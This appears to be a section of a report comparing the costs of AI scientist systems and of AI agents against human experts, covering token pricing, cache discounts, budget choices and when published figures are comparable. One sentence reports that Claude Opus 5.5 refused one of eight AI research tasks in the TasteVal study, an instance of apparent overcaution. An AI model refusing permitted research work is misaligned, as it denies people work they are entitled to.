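Tambi and colleagues priced their agents' usage of metered services at October 2026 list prices. An average attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort used 3,000 uncached input tokens, 2.31 million cache reads, 150,000 cache writes and 16,100 output tokens. Multiplying these by the list prices gives $1.55, which matches the reported $1.56 apart from rounding. At the August prices of Opus 4.8, the same tokens would cost $2.51.

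A paper can also state its price basis in a few lines. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), which studies how agents can reuse what they learned on earlier tasks, gives the source of its prices and their date, 23 May 2026. It lists cached input at one tenth of the normal price and says that it applied no batch discount, which providers offer for work that can wait.

Missing records can make repricing much less certain. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) describes a system that finds research papers matching a rough idea. The system used an average of 299,000 input and 89,000 output tokens per query, but 1,491 requests left no usage record, and the published averages do not separate cached from uncached input. At the former prices of two OpenAI research models, the recorded tokens would cost $6.57 or $1.31 per query. A separate sample of nine queries cost the team an average of 9.5 cents each. Yang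 and colleagues warn that these figures were calculated on different bases and do not show which system is the better value.

They also warn against treating a subscription price as the bill for a single query. A team on a flat-rate plan can avoid the problem by reporting the fee, the number of months, whatever else it used the plan for, and the token counts. Other subscribers can then see what they might pay, and everyone else can work out a metered price from the counts. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues reported nearly all of this, but a reader would also need cache-write counts and separate counts for each model to reprice their seven papers in full.

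## How do costs compare when one team measures every system?

When one team runs several systems on the same tasks and calculates their costs the same way, many differences between published figures disappear. The results still depend on the method of calculating costs, and the team has often built one of the systems.

### NanoResearch and two rivals

In *NanoResearch*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their own AI scientist system with four others on 20 machine-learning projects in areas such as image recognition, time series and audio. Claude wrote the project descriptions while playing 20 different scientists. It was told to come up with realistic, incremental problems with public datasets.

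Xu and colleagues give costs for only two of the four rivals: AI Scientist-v2 and EvoScientist, which is a team of agents that keeps a memory of strategies from earlier projects. The table shows the average cost per project, with GPU time at $2.00 an hour. The last column is the total divided by the share of runs that ended in a paper, assuming that the averages include unfinished runs.

| System | Model calls | GPU time | Total | Runs finished | Cost per finished paper |
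|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | $3.75 | $2.29 | $6.04 | 50% | $12.08 |
| EvoScientist | $0.91 | $2.03 | $2.94 | 75% | $3.93 |
| NanoResearch, round 1 | $0.65 | $3.51 | $4.16 | 100% | $4.16 |
| NanoResearch, round 2 | $0.28 | $2.26 | $2.54 | 100% | $2.54 |
| NanoResearch, round 3 | $0.24 | $1.19 | $1.43 | 100% | $1.43 |

In each new round, NanoResearch repeated the same project using what it had stored from earlier rounds. Xu and colleagues point out that the third round cost 76% less than a run of AI Scientist-v2. But a user has to pay for the first two rounds to get to the third, and all three together cost $8.13, more than one AI Scientist-v2 run. For a single attempt, EvoScientist was slightly cheaper than NanoResearch, even allowing for EvoScientist's failures.

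The first round of NanoResearch also used the most GPU time, so its cost ranking depends on the hourly GPU rate. Above about $5 an hour, it would cost more than a run of AI Scientist-v2. At the $6.88 an hour that *AIProver* used for an H100, the NanoResearch round would cost $12.72 and the AI Scientist-v2 run $11.62.

The test suited NanoResearch in other ways. Claude, still playing the scientist, gave feedback after every stage of a NanoResearch run, and one score measured how well the work matched the scientist's preferences. The cost table has no line for this feedback, which would take a real user's time, or for training the small planning model that NanoResearch updates after each round.

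A language model gave all the subjective scores. Three PhD researchers also tried the five systems on problems of their own. Xu and colleagues write that NanoResearch beat every other system on every measure from the first round, but their table shows one system scoring slightly higher on task performance in that round, 0.654 to NanoResearch's 0.647.

### Why did AI Scientist-v2 cost only $3.75?

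The $3.75 for model calls is less than a fifth of the $20 to $25 per run that hoangyell cites from the system's own repository. Failed runs explain part of the gap, because a run that stops early costs less. But even if the half that failed had cost nothing, the finished runs would have averaged only $7.50.

A shorter search probably explains much of the rest. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, AI Scientist-v2 made an average of 68 model calls and used 750,000 tokens in under two hours. That works out at an average of $5 per million tokens, a price at which $20 to $25 would buy 4 to 5 million. For the workshop papers, the developers allowed 57 experiment attempts. Each attempt needs at least one call to write the code, and the system makes further calls to repair it, draw figures and write the paper.

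The choice of model may matter too. The repository's estimate is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In their implementation details, Xu and colleagues list the models NanoResearch used at each stage but none for the systems it was compared with.

The same software can also cost far more to run than its repository suggests. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI Scientist-v2 at least 250 experiment attempts per run, and it generated 5 to 61 million output tokens. On one task with Claude Opus 4.8, it generated 43 to 61 million. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged in August, those tokens alone would cost about $1,080 to $1,520.

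### One price list for every system

In *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran three systems on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that model choice would not affect the comparison. The systems were EvoScientist; Agent Laboratory, which assigns agents to fixed phases of research; and ARK, which people can steer. The tasks came from published papers in several sciences. Each system received a research question, data and related literature, but not the paper itself.

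Liu and colleagues priced every run at DeepSeek's peak rates on 23 September 2026, which were $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. They applied no discount for cached input and left out the cost of scoring the results. The table shows averages for the unmodified systems. The last column, calculated from the individual scores, covers only the five tasks that all three systems attempted.

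| System | Tasks | Input tokens | Output tokens | Estimated cost | Score, all tasks | Score, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 10 | 4.3 million | 369,000 | $7.09 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| EvoScientist | 10 | 11.5 million | 70,000 | $15.44 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| ARK | 5 | 48.9 million | 1,220,000 | $69.31 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Liu and colleagues warn that the systems did different sets of tasks. ARK did five, while the other two did those five and five more, mostly in mathematics. This affects the ranking, since ARK has the highest average over its own tasks but EvoScientist did better on the five that all three systems did.

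By this accounting, EvoScientist was cheaper than ARK on the five tasks they shared. EvoScientist's ten tasks cost about $154 in total, so even if the shared tasks had accounted for all of that, they would have averaged $31 each, less than half of ARK's $69. EvoScientist also scored slightly higher, but each system attempted each task only once, so the difference in scores could be luck.

Cost can also change a lot within one system. Liu and colleagues tested versions of Agent Laboratory, ARK and EvoScientist in which the agents chose which agent should act next. Average scores rose for all three. The estimated cost fell by 39% for Agent Laboratory and 7% for ARK, but more than tripled for EvoScientist, to $50.40.

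As in *PersonaCUABench*, the missing cache discount could change the comparison. Input makes up 98% of EvoScientist's estimated cost and 79% of Agent Laboratory's. If 90% of each system's input had come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, EvoScientist would have cost about $3.16 and Agent Laboratory $2.53. EvoScientist would then cost 25% more than Agent Laboratory instead of more than twice as much.

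*AI CFD Scientist* (2026) applies the discount for cached tokens. It compares its own system with ARIS and DeepScientist on four experiments in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing liquids and gases. All three used GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's Codex, and their costs were close, at $41.19 for AI CFD Scientist, $41.92 for ARIS and $37.94 for DeepScientist. DeepScientist reread about 209 million tokens from the cache, so without the discount it would have cost about $273. AI CFD Scientist doesn't use caching, so its cost would have been the same.

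Even when costs are reported in tokens instead of dollars, which system looks more economical can depend on whether cache reads are counted. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports token counts with and without cache reads for two systems, CoEvolve and PiEvo. On one of five tasks, CoEvolve used about half as many tokens as PiEvo when cache reads were excluded (7.5 million against 14.5 million) but slightly more when they were included (350 million against 339 million).

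### Equal time, equal tokens or equal dollars?

Another approach is to give every system the same budget and compare the results, but each kind of budget favors different systems. An equal budget of experiment time favors systems that reason a lot about each experiment, because the reasoning doesn't count toward the limit. An equal token budget favors systems that generate few tokens and run long experiments. An equal dollar budget favors systems that use cheap models and make good use of caching, and the result can change when prices do.

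A limit on elapsed time favors fast models and agents that work in parallel. *SpecEvo* (2026) compares systems that search for better scientific algorithms under a three-hour limit. Its own system gives most of the routine work to a small model that costs $0.30 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-5. That system often used more tokens than the others, but its model calls cost 50% to 71% less, excluding the comparison with one system that also mixes cheap and expensive models.

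Du and Chung compared Station, which they developed, with AI Scientist-v2 and Codex Multiagent-v2, and gave each system the same experiment time. In Station, six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. In Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent gives tasks to others. AI Scientist-v2 was tested with three different models. Du and Chung took the main questions of three recent ICLR papers, withheld the findings and measured how many of those findings each system rediscovered without web access.

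Du and Chung found that Station's experiments ran for an average of 18 to 64 hours per run, depending on the task. They then ran each of the other systems for at least as long, to give every system a similar opportunity to test hypotheses while letting it work in its own way. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, Codex 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 between 14.4% and 20.6% depending on the model.

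The choice of budget probably doesn't explain Station's lead over AI Scientist-v2, which used more output tokens than Station in most cases. On a task about memory in recurrent neural networks, AI Scientist-v2 used 32 to 61 million output tokens, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 million for Station, and still recovered at most 11% of the findings on average. Some of its runs also had much more experiment time than Station's, because Du and Chung set only a minimum.

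Codex used fewer output tokens than Station, so an equal token budget could have helped Codex. But a third of the way through its runs, Station had already recovered 61.2% of the findings with 2.5 to 4.0 million output tokens. Full Codex runs used 1.8 to 4.3 million.

A comparison in dollars could still look different, because the study's resource table lists output tokens and hours but not input tokens. Each of Station's agents responds once in every time step, with a history of up to about 300,000 tokens. Over 300 steps, six agents could read as many as 540 million tokens, not counting the coding assistant that runs their experiments. The published figures show that Station found more in the same experiment time, but they don't show the cost of each finding.

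### Agents and human experts under the same budget

METR (2026) proposes comparing agents with people at every level of spending by plotting performance against total cost, including tokens, experiments and labor, with one curve for agents and one for humans. Agents may do better than people with budgets of up to a few hundred dollars but worse with larger ones. METR calls the budget at which the two curves cross the "expenditure horizon". As a first step, it estimated the human curve for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further improvement of 1% in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

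In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) collected data for both curves. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code without being told whether it is working for a human or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 and last up to 120 hours total.

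Twenty-four experts with relevant research experience took part, at least two per task. The human standard for each task is the best expert's attempt. Most of the 20 models made six attempts at each task. The table shows some of the results. A compute efficiency of 2 means the model needed half as much GPU time as the best expert to reach the same score. The last column compares final scores, where 1 is the best expert's score and 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution.

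| Researcher | Compute efficiency | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
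| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the model calls of every agent involved and GPU time at $2.50 an hour. An expert's attempt, calculated on the same basis with salary at $119 an hour, cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Most of that was salary, since the median expert worked 67 hours, which would cost about $7,970. Both totals include labor, model calls and hardware, whereas Anthropic's comparison of $4 and $150 an hour left out different costs on each side.

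The model would still be cheaper under quite different assumptions. At a student's wage of $20 an hour, 67 hours would cost $1,340, nearly five times as much as the entire Opus 5.5 attempt. If someone had to check the model's work at $119 an hour, they could spend 74 hours on it before the model stopped being cheaper.

The human standard also costs more than $9,123, because it is the best of three attempts on average. Paying for all three would cost about $27,400 per task. The score for Opus 5.5 is an average over its attempts, so it doesn't benefit from selecting the best one.

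Jaffe and Sherburn plotted score against spending for each of four tasks. On all four, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the human experts and cost less, so the curves didn't cross within the budgets tested. They also found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more GPU time.

The size of the model's advantage is uncertain. Human performance varied widely, and most tasks had only two or three experts, so one more strong recruit could have raised the human standard. The same model's results also often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. This is why the intervals in the table are so wide, and why those for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed its result. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend over time than in the figure for any one model.

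The tasks also suited the models in some ways. Each had a quick and reliable score, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. No experts attempted that version, so it's unknown how much their efficiency would have fallen. The experts also could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, as researchers today normally can.

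The $282 could also be lower. When Opus 4.8 did both the research and the coding, without the separate coding agent and the models that monitored it, its model calls cost $101 per attempt instead of $190, and its efficiency was about the same. The relative difference is smaller once up to $100 for 40 hours of GPU time is added, which brings the totals to about $201 and $290. In earlier tests, a small change to make better use of caching cut the cost of the researcher model's calls about fivefold without affecting its performance.

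### Which published figures can be compared?

Two published costs can show that one system is cheaper than another only if both systems did the same task and their results met the same standard. The totals must also include the same kinds of cost and use prices from the same date.

The quality condition is the hardest to meet exactly, but it matters less when one system is both cheaper and better. *CoEvoBench* (2026) tested five models as researchers trying to improve a small language model, with a second model acting as a teacher. GPT-6 Astra scored 31.2% and cost $102 to $103 in total for model calls, while Claude Opus 5 scored 24.2% and cost $164 to $178. Astra is therefore a better choice than Opus on that task. GLM-5.3 cost $47 to $55 but scored 12.2%, so choosing between it and Astra depends on how much the higher score is worth to the user.

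Astra costs $100 and Opus 5 costs $120 when the totals exclude the teacher model, a saving of 17%, but the saving rises to about 40% when they include it. Totals therefore need to cover the same costs to be comparable.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, gives a similar comparison between harnesses. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex cost $2.21 and scored 41.9, while the open-source harness OpenHands cost about five times as much ($10.74) and scored 37.9. Claude Code scored higher than either, at 46.7, but cost $12.67.

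*Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) compares the costs of two systems, GeoEvolve and OpenEvolve, at August 2026 list prices. A search of 100 steps cost about $6 with GeoEvolve and $11 with OpenEvolve. Prompt length helps explain the difference, because OpenEvolve's prompts stayed near 42,000 tokens while GeoEvolve's dropped back to about 7,000 at the start of each round.

The table applies the four conditions to some of the comparisons in this section.

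| Figures compared | Same task | Same quality standard | Same costs included | Same price date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and human experts (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Seven of eight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 (*CoEvoBench*) | Yes | Astra cheaper and better | Yes | Yes |
| EvoScientist and ARK (Liu and colleagues) | Five shared tasks | Yes, but one run each | Yes | Yes |
| EvoScientist and AI Scientist-v2 (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | Different completion rates | Yes | Rivals' models not listed |
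| Station and AI Scientist-v2 (Du and Chung) | Yes | Yes | No dollar costs | No dollar costs |
| AI Scientist-v2 at $3.75 and at $20–25 | No | No | Roughly | No |

Among comparisons of people with agents, the one between human experts and Opus 5.5 comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Among comparisons of AI systems, the CoEvoBench pair meets them most clearly. The costs per pass that Wen and Liu report for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna also meet them if checking and measurements are free. In the NanoResearch study, the most useful comparison may be between EvoScientist and AI Scientist-v2, because Xu and colleagues built neither.

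Figures from different developers almost never meet the conditions for a fair comparison. For example, the $15 reported for a paper in 2024 and the $65 reported for a revised paper in *AppliedScientist* differ in the task, the standard, the costs included and the date of the prices.
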